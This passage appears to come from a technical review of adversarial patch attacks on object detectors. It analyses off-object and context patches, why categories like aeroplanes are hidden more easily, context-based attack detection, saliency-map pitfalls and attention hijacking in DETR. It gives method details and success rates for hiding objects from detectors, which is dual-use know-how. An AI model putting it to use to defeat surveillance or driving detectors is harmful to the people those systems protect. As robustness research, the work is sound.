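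Blurring gives mixed evidence about how these patches work. When Saha and colleagues applied a 7 × 7 blur to images with universal patches, mAP recovered from 56.24% to 71.53%. A blur of that size removes fine detail but leaves the large shapes and colours of a 100-pixel patch, so the original patches did not work mainly by showing something recognisable. Patches trained with the blur reduced mAP to 53.25%, so coarser patterns can work too, but this does not show whether those patterns resemble anything in a natural scene.

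In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, Li and Shafto (2024) altered one object in a COCO photograph to disrupt the detection of another that did not overlap it. The attack succeeded against all five detectors they tried, including YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. It worked more often when the altered object was large and close to the target. It also worked more often when the detector's initial confidence in the target was low, as the detection-margin explanation predicts.

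Li and Shafto also altered arbitrary squares instead of objects, which worked against every detector too. An attacker therefore doesn't need to alter a related object nearby, such as the keyboard beside a computer mouse. The importance of size and distance is also consistent with a spatial route, although nearby things may provide more useful context too. Li and Shafto computed a new alteration for each photograph, so their results are weaker evidence about whether a single printed patch would work in many scenes.

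These experiments show that a patch can affect the detection of objects it does not touch, but they give little support to the idea that patches imitate meaningful context. A more direct test of that idea would limit the attacker to natural photographs as patches. If a picture of a kitchen hid boats much better than a picture of a harbour did, on several independently trained detectors, that would be good evidence for it.

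### Patterned ground around an aircraft

Attacks on aerial detectors, which find objects in pictures taken from above, seem at first to provide that support. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) place a pattern on the ground around an aircraft and leave the aircraft uncovered. They chose this position partly because heat maps of the detectors' attention highlighted the surroundings, and partly because earlier patches had worked better when they were larger and closer to the target.

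To make the pattern, they start with a picture of a model plane and optimise only the pixels around its outline. The loss combines the average objectness of the detected objects with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera might not capture them. During training they paste the whole square, including the pictured plane, beside real aircraft, so the pattern has to work on both the plane it surrounds and the planes next to it.

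For its physical test, *CBA* printed the patterns and photographed 18 model planes of 1:400 scale. The table gives the paper's figures for the detectors' average confidence in the planes, with any detection below 0.2 counted as zero. The patches on and beside the planes come from an earlier method called APPA. Each pattern was made for the detector it was tested on.

| Detector | No patch | Patch on plane | Patch beside plane | Pattern around plane |
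|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.894 | 0.941 | 0.000 |

The surrounding pattern was the strongest of the three against every detector here, even though it covered no part of the plane. Patches beside the plane had little effect. The printed strips that Du and colleagues laid around a car worked much better, so nearby patches can work physically without covering the object. These results don't show a strong effect from patches farther away.

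The surrounding patterns also transferred between detectors, unlike the patches that Labarbarie and colleagues tested. In a shorter paper by the same team, *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023), a pattern made for YOLOv5 lowered average confidence to 0.128 on Faster R-CNN, 0.029 on Swin Transformer and 0.034 on FreeAnchor. On Faster R-CNN, it was more effective than the pattern made for that detector. Patterns made for YOLOv2, however, worked poorly on most other detectors.

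This could mean that the detectors had all learned the same thing about where aircraft belong, and that the pattern contradicted it. But a pattern that touches the plane on all sides could also make its outline harder to pick out, as camouflage does, which would affect many detectors in the same way. Lian and colleagues report no test with an unusual but non-adversarial background, such as carpet or printed foliage, which would help distinguish these explanations. They put APPA patches of the same size in the same position, and these barely changed the predictions, so a busy printed background is not enough by itself to hide a plane.

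An aircraft's shape also complicates the comparison with corner patches. A rectangular box around a plane includes the ground between the wings, nose and tail, so part of the surrounding pattern lies inside the box. Even the older R-CNN, which processed each region separately, would have received those pixels. The pattern is off the object, but it can affect the detector's decision about the plane without the large receptive field that a corner patch needs.

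## Why some object categories are hidden more easily than others

The same attack can remove most detections of one category and leave another almost untouched. When Saha and colleagues put universal patches in the corner of PASCAL VOC photographs, AP fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes and from 87.59% to 42.07% for trains. For dining tables it barely changed, from 77.39% to 77.12%. Aeroplanes and trains are extreme examples, and the full results give weaker support to the explanation that the detector relies on typical surroundings, such as sky or tracks, to recognise them.

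### What each category lost

The table sorts the categories by how many AP points they lost to a universal patch. It also shows how many they lost to per-image patches, and how many they lost to new universal patches when the detector had been trained on out-of-context objects. The last column gives the share of photographs that Saha and colleagues excluded because an object of that category overlapped the patch's position.

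| Category | Clean AP | AP with universal patch | Loss | Loss, per-image patches | Loss, out-of-context training | Photographs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25% | 29.66% | 49.6 | 34.2 | 9.1 | 34% |
| Train | 87.59% | 42.07% | 45.5 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 43% |
| Bird | 77.19% | 39.70% | 37.5 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 37% |
| Cat | 80.59% | 44.41% | 36.2 | 23.7 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Boat | 63.88% | 34.14% | 29.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 35% |
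| TV or monitor | 76.56% | 47.96% | 28.6 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 27% |
| Motorbike | 84.78% | 59.16% | 25.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 39% |
| Cow | 85.76% | 61.94% | 23.8 | 31.2 | 0.7 | 31% |
| Car | 79.47% | 60.26% | 19.2 | 17.6 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Sheep | 89.05% | 69.87% | 19.2 | 24.4 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Dog | 86.65% | 67.52% | 19.1 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 44% |
| Bus | 80.61% | 65.21% | 15.4 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Horse | 81.32% | 67.82% | 13.5 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38% |
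| Bicycle | 83.17% | 71.51% | 11.7 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 24% |
| Potted plant | 56.82% | 46.17% | 10.7 | 18.8 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Person | 75.41% | 65.20% | 10.2 | 15.8 | 1.8 | 39% |
| Chair | 64.92% | 58.28% | 6.6 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 17% |
| Bottle | 49.70% | 44.67% | 5.0 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Sofa | 76.96% | 72.04% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 0.8 | 23% |
| Dining table | 77.39% | 77.12% | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 14% |

Each universal figure comes from a single patch, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training, though the highest and lowest figures probably aren't. Saha and colleagues also made new patches for versions of YOLOv2 trained with gradient penalties or on patched images, and aeroplanes and trains were among the three worst-hit categories in all four. Dining tables never lost more than 0.3 points on any version of the detector. But the patch was always in the same corner of the same photographs,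 so its position could still explain these results.

The order also depends on patch size. With a universal patch 75 pixels wide instead of 100, aeroplanes still lost the most, at 12.8 points, but trains lost only 2.6 and dropped from second to thirteenth.

How easily a patch hides a category also depends on the photographs. On the KITTI driving photographs, cars lost 46% of their clean AP and people lost 34%, compared with 24% and 14% on PASCAL VOC, so cars were easier to hide than people in both collections. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC and may have been less confident on the unfamiliar street scenes even without a patch.

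### What the rank correlations show

Saha and colleagues do not report correlations, but their tables contain enough data to calculate several. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the categories on two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a category's two ranks, and n is the number of categories. The result is +1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. For clean AP and the loss to universal patches, Σd² is 866, so ρ = 1 − 5196/7980 = 0.35.

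| Compared with the loss to universal patches | ρ |
|---|---|
| Loss to per-image patches | +0.83 |
| Share of photographs excluded | +0.56 |
| Clean AP | +0.35 |
| Fall in clean AP with 1 × 1 filters | +0.08 |
| Photographs in PASCAL VOC's 2007 training and validation sets | +0.03 |
| Fall in clean AP with out-of-context training | −0.06 |
| All the category's test photographs, before exclusions | −0.21 |
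| Photographs used to make the patch | −0.56 |

With only twenty categories, a correlation has to be above about 0.45 or below −0.45 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 95% interval around 0.56 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.8. Testing seven irrelevant factors would also produce at least one "significant" result about 30% of the time. A correlation near zero is evidence against a strong relationship, but twenty categories are too few to show which of two moderately good explanations is better.

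If the detection-margin explanation is right, categories the detector finds easily should lose less AP. The correlation between clean AP and AP loss is weakly positive, though. This is partly because a category with a high AP has more to lose, but the correlation is still +0.29 when the loss is measured as a share of clean AP. However, this correlation is a poor test of detection margin, because a patch that lowered every dining-table score by the same amount would not change the order of those scores, and so would not change the AP for dining tables.

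Categories with more photographs for making the patch lost less, which is odd because more examples should produce a better patch. The correlation is −0.56, but it weakens to −0.21 when the count includes the excluded photographs, so much of it probably comes from the exclusions. The loss is almost unrelated to the number of photographs in the 2007 training and validation sets, which the detector probably learned from, so there is little sign that vulnerable categories are simply those the detector has seen less often.

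The share of excluded photographs roughly indicates how close a category's objects usually are to the patch. Dining tables, bottles and chairs rarely reach the top-left corner, and they lost little. Cats reach it most often and lost 36 points. Aeroplanes and people fit this pattern less well, with similar exclusion rates but very different losses. The indicator also doesn't separate object size from position, and it describes the photographs that Saha and colleagues removed, not those they tested.

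A better test would measure the gap between the patch and each object, then compare categories at equal gaps. It would also help to train patches for the bottom of the frame. If closeness to the patch explains why some categories are easier to hide, dining tables should then become easier to hide and aeroplanes harder.

Small objects could be easier or harder to hide than large ones. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested how well ten vision networks could retrieve matching objects when everything except the object was removed from the image. The networks kept only 4% to 33% of their full-image performance for the smallest third of objects, compared with 47% to 98% for the largest third. If a corner patch works by corrupting context, small objects should therefore be easier to hide. But the patch affected bottles and potted plants, which are usually small in photographs, much less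 than trains and cats, which often fill the frame.

Large objects extend closer to the patch, which may outweigh the detector's lower reliance on context to recognize them. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an object in the average PASCAL VOC category fills 24.1% of the image, about four times the area of the 100-pixel patch. Saha and colleagues do not give object sizes by category, so a proper test would compare large and small objects within each category.

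### Sky, tracks and other typical scenes

Aeroplanes, trains, birds and boats, four of the five worst-hit categories, fit the typical-scene explanation well. Backgrounds carry information about categories. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that replacing natural backgrounds with black, white or noise lowered recognition by about 12 to 16 percentage points, and that models made systematic predictions from backgrounds with no object in them. However, a particular detector may not depend on this information.

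Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, estimated how much two image classifiers depended on context for each PASCAL VOC category. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the image, and calculated

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

A high ratio means that a classifier relies heavily on context. An older kind of classifier, based on statistics of local image features, had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, apparently because it relied on water and sky. The deep network used context least for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and TVs. The typical-scene explanation predicts that universal patches would affect these seven categories less than the others, but in the experiment by Saha and colleagues they lost an average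 of 29.9 points, compared with 15.6 for the other 13.

This comparison is limited because Bach and colleagues studied a network that labelled whole images, not YOLOv2. They also note that the box around an aeroplane taking off contains a lot of background, so their ratio may count some of the network's use of the sky as use of the aeroplane.

Two of the modified detectors offer a check on how much YOLOv2 relies on context for each category. Out-of-context training made backgrounds less reliable, so it should have lowered clean AP most for categories that depend on typical scenes. AP for aeroplanes rose slightly, from 79.25% to 79.93%, while AP for chairs fell by 20 points. With 1 × 1 filters, which limit how far the detector can gather information, sofas lost the most clean AP, at 34 points, although the corner patch had lowered their AP by only 5. Across the 20 categories, neither change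 in clean AP is related to the patch's effect. The 1 × 1 result is harder to interpret because small filters also stop the detector from taking in the whole of a large object.

Out-of-context training reduced the loss caused by patches from 49.6 to 9.1 points for aeroplanes (82%) and from 45.5 to 12.9 for trains (72%), the categories with the largest losses. Categories that appear in many settings benefited about as much, with reductions of 83% for people, 83% for cars, 72% for dogs and 69% for cats. The average reduction over all categories was 74%. The results for aeroplanes and trains therefore do not prove that the patches had exploited sky and tracks. Boats and cows, with reductions of 86% and 97%, better fit the explanation that patches exploit an object's typical scene.

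The categories also stayed in largely the same order after the training, with a correlation of +0.70 between the old and new losses. If dependence on scenes had caused most of the differences, weakening that dependence should have changed the order more. Saha and colleagues pasted each object at its original position in the new photograph, so the training preserved any link between a category and its usual place in the frame. The stable order therefore fits an explanation based on closeness to the patch, though it doesn't prove it.

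### Whether the pattern repeats

Saha and colleagues found nearly the same order with per-image patches that lowered objectness instead of the category's probability. The correlation between the two sets of losses is +0.85 in their supplementary results. The vulnerable categories are therefore vulnerable even when the attacker doesn't target evidence for them. Cats were the main exception, losing 23.7 points to the first kind of patch and 9.1 to the second.

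Categories that are easy to hide can be hard to fake. When Saha and colleagues tried to make YOLOv2 give every object the same wrong label, "person" worked best, with an mAP of 28.6% against the false labels, while "aeroplane" was second-worst of the 20, at 13.1%. The correlation between success at faking a category and the loss from universal patches is −0.15.

The order of categories found by Saha and colleagues does not repeat for on-object patches either. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* tested a patch trained to hide people on all 20 PASCAL VOC categories, with a grey patch as a control. The loss in AP beyond that caused by the grey patch has a correlation of −0.20 with Saha and colleagues' order. The grey patch alone cut the AP for aeroplanes from 77.5% to 3.0%, which left almost nothing for the adversarial pattern to remove, so the experiment can't show whether aeroplanes are unusually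 vulnerable to the pattern itself.

There is little evidence on whether aeroplanes and trains are still the easiest categories to hide from newer detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures attack strength by mAP over all classes, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests only people, so neither set of results can be used to compare categories.

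Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare categories in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, but mainly for false detections. They trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to recognise 21 snacks and 10 fruits, then made patches intended to make the detector report a chosen product. On YOLOv5, the success rate for snacks averaged about a third, but it reached 79% for one snack and 100% for one fruit. Similar products were vulnerable on both detectors.

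When Na and colleagues showed the patches to a camera in a mock store, the products that had been easy to fake in digital tests were again among the easiest. All the products were on the same kind of shelf, so differences in their typical scenes are unlikely to explain this. The products' appearance may matter more, although colour similarity between patch and product correlated at only 0.28 with success in a related attack that changed one product's label to another.

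### Objects that usually appear together

Some object categories, such as chairs and dining tables, often appear together. A detector that has learned this pattern could use a visible chair as evidence for a table, so hiding the chair might make the table harder to detect.

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) measured how a segmentation network's recognition of one object depends on others in the scene, without using patches. The researchers removed one object from a photograph and checked whether the network still labelled the remaining objects correctly. For each pair of categories, they recorded how often removing one affected the other. Repeating the test with an adversarial patch on the first object, instead of removing it, would show whether hiding that object can also hide objects that usually appear with it, as long as the patch did not affect those objects directly.

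*Making an Invisibility Cloak* suggests that its "person" patch may have worked on almost every category because people appear alongside most kinds of object. A simpler possible explanation is that the patch was just stronger than the others. In the same results, it lowered the AP for horses to 8.3%, while a patch trained on horses lowered it only to 27.9%. The "horse" patch was evidently weak, since even a plain grey patch lowered the AP further, to 22.7%.

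Co-occurrence can also help a defender notice an attack. If a patch makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the crossing and street nameplate nearby still suggest a junction. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that looks for such inconsistencies in the output of Faster R-CNN. It uses four kinds of context: other regions on the same object, other objects, nearby background and the scene as a whole.

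The system treats each region proposed by Faster R-CNN as a node in a graph and connects it to every other region and to a node for the whole scene. Information passes between the nodes, and learned gates control how much each region's features change in response. The region's original features and the gate values together form its context profile:

x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

Here r is the region's original features and the γ terms are the gates. For each category, Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on profiles from clean images. When the detector labels a region "speed limit sign", the system passes the region's profile to the autoencoder for that category. A large reconstruction error suggests the label doesn't fit. A separate autoencoder for background is meant to catch hidden objects, which the detector has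 mistaken for background.

Li and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an attacked region gets a higher error than a clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows results for digital attacks inside an object's box.

| Method | Wrong label, PASCAL VOC | Wrong label, COCO | Hidden object, PASCAL VOC | Hidden object, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
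| Co-occurrence statistics | 0.675 | 0.605 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Region features only | 0.866 | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Full context profile | 0.938 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.984 |

Simple co-occurrence statistics were not much better than chance. Adding explicit relationships to the region features clearly helped with wrong labels but hardly helped with hidden objects. The detector's large receptive fields already give the region features some information about the surroundings, so this result doesn't show that context is useless for finding hidden objects.

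The relationships helped most when false alarms had to be rare. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had mislabelled, the full system caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% for region features alone. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the figures were 93% and 91%.

As the number of objects in the image increased, performance in most cases fell or stayed level at first and then improved. Li and colleagues suggest that adding a few objects makes each one smaller, leaving fewer regions to compare within it, while adding little information about how objects relate. In their account, a crowded image provides enough of this information to outweigh the loss. This is plausible, but crowded photographs also differ from simple ones in other ways that might explain the pattern.

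A crowded scene may make an attack easier to notice without making the detector harder to fool. The connections between objects can also cause false alarms. In one example, an attack that changed a horse's label altered the context profile of a person in the same picture, and the system wrongly flagged the person as attacked, although Li and colleagues say this was rare. *ADC*, by Yin, Li and colleagues, later showed that attackers can often satisfy such consistency checks while still fooling the detector.

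## Attention and saliency as explanations

The experiments so far changed the image and counted the objects that the detector stopped detecting. Two candidate explanations concern what happens inside the detector, and researchers often describe both by saying that a patch draws the model's "attention". The saliency explanation concerns which regions contribute most to the output, while the attention explanation concerns the weights that a transformer gives to different locations.

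Researchers can compute a saliency map for almost any network. The map is an estimate for one chosen output, made after the network has run. Attention weights, by contrast, are part of a transformer's own calculation. A convolutional detector such as YOLOv3 has none, so attention weights can't explain most of the results described so far.

If a detector finds a dog beside a plain square but misses it beside an adversarial square of the same size, the adversarial pattern caused the miss. A saliency map adds nothing to this if it shows only that the pattern influenced the output. To explain why the patch works in some scenes and fails in others, the map has to provide more information, for example by helping to predict the scenes in which the patch will succeed.

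### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making saliency maps. It starts from one output, y, such as the confidence of a detected boat, and the activations Aₖ(i, j) of an intermediate layer, where k is the channel and (i, j) the location. It first averages the derivative of y over all Z locations in each channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all locations

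The result, αₖ, estimates how much channel k matters to the output. The brightness of the heat map at each location is then

G(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

A location is bright if the channels that raise y are active there. The maximum removes every location whose total is negative.

For many image classifiers, averaging the derivatives loses no information. If a classifier averages each channel over the whole image and then adds up the channels with weights wₖ, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every location, so its average is also wₖ/Z. But in a detector, the score of a box depends on where the activations are, and averaging the derivatives discards that information.

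Saha and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a photograph of three boats. They made a Grad-CAM map for the detection of the right-most boat, and it highlighted all three. Their alternative, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies each activation by the derivative at the same location before adding up the channels:

G̃(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ (∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

The table works through an invented example with four locations and one channel, which responds to boats. The output y is the score of the right-hand boat.

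| | Left boat | Middle boat | Right boat | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Derivative of y | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DetGrad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average derivative, 0.2, so all three boats are equally bright in the map. The other two boats have no effect on y in this example, but the map makes it look as if the detector uses them as context. A Grad-CAM map of a crowded scene is therefore weak evidence that a detector depends on an object's surroundings.

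Saha and colleagues also used DetGrad-CAM to compare the ordinary YOLOv2 with the version they had trained with a gradient penalty. The maps suggested that the penalized version used less context. But the penalty acted directly on the derivatives that DetGrad-CAM uses to make its maps, so the maps aren't independent evidence that the training worked as intended.

### A nearby object that switches a patch on

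*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct saliency evidence on context. It describes stop-sign patches designed so that their effect depends on another object. With the same patch, the detector still finds the sign when it stands alone but misses it when the chosen object is nearby.

In the digital tests, the nearby object was a frisbee, and an attack counted as successful only if the detector found the sign without the frisbee and missed it with the frisbee. On backgrounds from COCO, the success rate was 85.4% for YOLOv3, 87.9% for YOLOv5 and 69.9% for EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. Jiang and colleagues also made patches that hid the sign only when the frisbee was absent, which succeeded at similar rates of 84.7%, 90.5% and 72.0%.

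The surroundings can therefore determine whether a fixed patch works. But Jiang and colleagues optimised these patches to depend on a particular object, and describe them as much more sensitive to the background than conventional adversarial examples. Their results show that such dependence is possible, not how ordinary patches behave.

The patches also don't seem to exploit a general association between the two objects. When Jiang and colleagues tested a patch made for one YOLO model on the other, it succeeded about half the time. Patches transferred between the YOLO models and EfficientDet succeeded 26% to 31% of the time. If the patches relied on something all detectors learn about signs and their surroundings, they should have transferred better.

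In a physical test with the camera 5 m away, YOLOv5 missed the sign in 95.5% of cases when a traffic cone was within 5 cm of it, but in only 51.5% when the cone was 15 to 20 cm away. Beyond 30 cm, the cone's effect was negligible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that they trained the patch with too few cone positions, or that the detector's receptive fields limited the effect. A hard limit from the receptive field is unlikely, because a 30 cm gap at 5 m covers only about 60 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It is more plausible that the cone's influence fades gradually with distance, or that the training included too few positions.

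Jiang and colleagues made saliency maps for a few images. Without the cone, the stop sign was the brightest region. When the cone was present and the detector missed the sign, the cone was the brightest region and the sign was dark. When the attack failed and the detector still found the sign, both were fairly bright, although the sign was dimmer than it was without the cone. They conclude that the patch works by shifting the model's attention from the sign to the cone.

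The maps fit that description, but they have other possible explanations. Jiang and colleagues do not name the saliency method, and the result depends on which output the map explains. If it explains only the objects the detector still reports, the brightness will move elsewhere once the detector stops reporting the sign, regardless of how the patch works. Researchers also often rescale each map so that its brightest point has the same value. If that was done here, a bright cone would make the sign look dimmer even if the sign's contribution had not changed.

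The maps also seem to omit one of the causes. The detector misses the sign only when both the cone and the patch on the sign are present. Yet in the successful attack, the map is bright on the cone and dark on the sign. This doesn't match the usual saliency explanation, in which the patch becomes the most influential region.

### Measuring the interaction between patch and context

Jiang and colleagues also define mathematically how much a patch and its context depend on each other. They borrow the definition from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's reward among its members. Here the "players" are parts of the image, and the reward v is a number computed from the model's output. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward when it joins different groups of other players.

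For one part of the patch, a, and one part of the context, c, the interaction index is

I(a, c) = (average contribution of a with c present) − (average contribution of a with c absent)

If the patch and the cone are each a single player, this reduces to

I = [v(patch and cone) − v(cone)] − [v(patch) − v(neither)]

This has the same form as D, the patch-by-background interaction, where the two backgrounds are the scene with the cone and the scene without it. Suppose the sign's logit is 3.0 with neither the patch nor the cone, 2.8 with only the cone, 2.5 with only the patch and −1.0 with both. The patch lowers the logit by 0.5 when the cone is absent and by 3.8 when it is present, so the interaction is −3.3.

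*SwitchPatch* compares success rates only between the two conditions with the patch, so the comparison doesn't subtract any effect the nearby object has by itself.

With more than two players, the index becomes slow to calculate. If an image has 30 parts, each pair has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible groups of the other 28 parts, so researchers have to approximate. They also have to decide how to represent absent parts. Jiang and colleagues set absent pixels to zero, but a picture with blacked-out areas is unlike anything in the detector's training data. They also average the index over all pairs of patch and context parts. If one pair has an interaction of +2 and another −2, the average is zero even though both pairs interact.

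Jiang and colleagues try to prove that some interaction always exists. Their first proposition is that, for any nonlinear model trained end to end and any object in its input, some part of the object interacts with something elsewhere in the image. This is false. A counterexample is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂²

where x₁ belongs to the object and x₂ to the surroundings. The function is nonlinear, but the interaction is

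f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0) = 0

for all values of x₁ and x₂. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, for instance, it is 25 − 9 − 16 + 0 = 0.

When the proof calculates what one player contributes without the other, it mistakenly includes groups that contain the other player. These extra terms cancel the first player's contribution with the other present, leaving a measure of what the first player contributes by itself. In the example, x₂ contributes 16 by itself, so the remainder is nonzero even though the interaction is zero.

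The proposition would need the stronger condition that the model can't be written as a function of the object plus a function of everything else. Real detectors usually meet this condition because they combine features from different regions and then apply nonlinear steps. Even a single unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) meets it. The unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is missing, so the interaction is 1.

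Even the corrected proposition would not establish how large the interaction is or how far it reaches. The YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its later layers also combines neighbouring regions, but the corner patch had no effect on it, so experiments are needed to determine whether context makes a practical difference to a patch.

### What a saliency map can miss

Grad-CAM is poorly suited to finding a patch that hides an object, because it keeps only the regions that raise the score. Suppose an object's score is

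y = max(0, e − 2p)

where e is the evidence from the object and p is an activation produced by the patch. With e = 3 and no patch, y is 3. If the patch produces p = 1, it lowers y to 1. The derivative with respect to p is −2, so the patch's contribution to the map is −2, which the method replaces with zero. If p rises to 2, y falls to 0. A small change in p then has no effect, so the derivative is zero as well. In both cases the patch is dark on the map, although it lowered the score.

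Maps that keep negative contributions would solve the first problem but not the second. When an object vanishes from the detector's output, there is also no reported box to explain. A researcher can instead explain the raw score of the box that covered the object in the clean image, but has to choose that box explicitly.

Real patches can hide objects without looking like objects themselves, so a patch doesn't always work by becoming the most prominent object in the scene. Saha and colleagues scored their corner patches so that the patches could not succeed just by becoming "the most salient object", and they still worked. Objectness maps by Labarbarie and colleagues showed that such a patch can even lower objectness around itself. A saliency map might still highlight the patch, because the objectness at one location doesn't measure how much that location affects other boxes.

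A map may also look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values and making the map again. A map that explains the trained network should change. Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that often produces sharp outlines of objects, was mostly highlighting edges in the image, and randomising the later layers hardly changed its maps.

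A saliency map should at least pass this test, which shows that the map depends on the network's weights but not that the bright regions caused the output. A deletion test comes closer to showing this. The researcher covers the brightest region and, separately, a dark region of the same size, then checks whether covering the bright one changes the score more. The covering adds an unusual pattern that can itself affect the score, so trying several kinds of filling would be better than using one.

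Removing the cone in *SwitchPatch* serves as a natural deletion test, because the detector then finds the sign again. The cone's importance on the map is therefore accurate, at least in that example. Covering the patch while leaving the cone in place would test whether the dark region matters too. An attacker who knows which saliency method an investigator will use could also design a patch to mislead it. Saha and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial patches can fool both interpretation methods and the networks those methods are meant to explain.

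### How attention weights work

DETR, the original transformer-based detector, first runs a convolutional network that turns the image into a grid of features. It treats each grid location as a token, a list of numbers that the transformer processes as one unit. In each attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights and uses them to average the values:

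Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. For one query q and the key kⱼ at location j, the attention logit is zⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d. The softmax function turns these logits into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Because of the exponential, one key can receive nearly all the weight. A key with a logit of 4 receives 36% of the weight when 99 other keys each have a logit of 0, and a key with a logit of 8 receives 97%. With 399 other keys, the key with a logit of 8 still receives 88%.

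Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention* that a patch can exploit this. They found that the queries and keys in a trained transformer often form two separate clusters, some distance apart. If all the queries lie in roughly the same direction, moving one key in that direction raises its logit for all of them.

For example, take d = 4 and two queries, (4, 1, 0, 0) and (4, −1, 0, 0). A key at (0, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 0 for both. If a patch moves the key to (4, 0, 0, 0), its logit becomes 16/2 = 8 for both, and the key receives nearly all of each query's attention weight. If the second query were (−4, −1, 0, 0) instead, the same move would lower its logit to −8. The patch can draw attention weight from every query only because the queries point in similar directions.

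Training also makes the keys easier to move, because the matrices that turn features into queries and keys come to magnify small changes more. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the greatest magnification as the largest singular value of the two matrices' product. In the first six layers of DETR's encoder, it was between 8 and 50 after training, compared with about 1.3 with random starting weights.

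They tested the attack on four versions of DETR with 100 COCO photographs, making a new patch for each photograph. The patch was near the top-left corner and covered less than 0.64% of the image. They ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch and any real objects there. The table shows mAP for patches 64 pixels wide. The "detection" patches targeted the detector's output, the "attention" patches targeted only the attention logits in the first encoder layer, and the "combined" patches targeted both. R50 is a smaller feature extractor than R101, and DC5 marks versions with twice the grid resolution.

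| Version of DETR | Clean | Detection | Attention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00% | 34.91% | 29.52% | 21.03% |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25% | 17.67% | 15.03% | 7.34% |
| R101 | 54.41% | 31.76% | 2.05% | 2.07% |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74% | 34.71% | 10.18% | 4.19% |

The attention patches did more damage than the detection patches on all four versions, even though their loss had no term for objects. On R101, a tiny patch in the corner eliminated almost all correct detections across the image. This fits the attention explanation well, because dot-product attention lets information pass directly between any two locations.

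Reducing the patch's width from 64 to 48 pixels, which removed 44% of its area, still weakened the combined attack, raising mAP by 8 to 14 points. A patch may therefore fail from farther away, even on a detector with global attention, because it covers too few pixels to move the key far enough.

### How the scene could affect attention

The weight that a patch receives depends on all the other keys as well as its own:

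a_patch = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zₘ − z_patch)), summed over the other keys

Scene content can therefore change a patch's attention weight even when the patch and its logit stay the same, because higher logits elsewhere in the scene reduce its share. Suppose the patch's key has a logit of 8 and there are 99 other keys. If all the others have a logit of 0, the patch receives 97% of the weight. If ten of them belong to prominent objects and have a logit of 6, while the rest stay at 0, the patch receives only 42%.

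The scene can also change the patch's own logit. A different scene produces different queries, which may align less closely with the patch's key. The key can change too, because the convolutional network that computes it takes in some of the patch's surroundings. Poor lighting could weaken the pattern and reduce the logit from 8 to 4, which would cut the weight from 97% to 36%.

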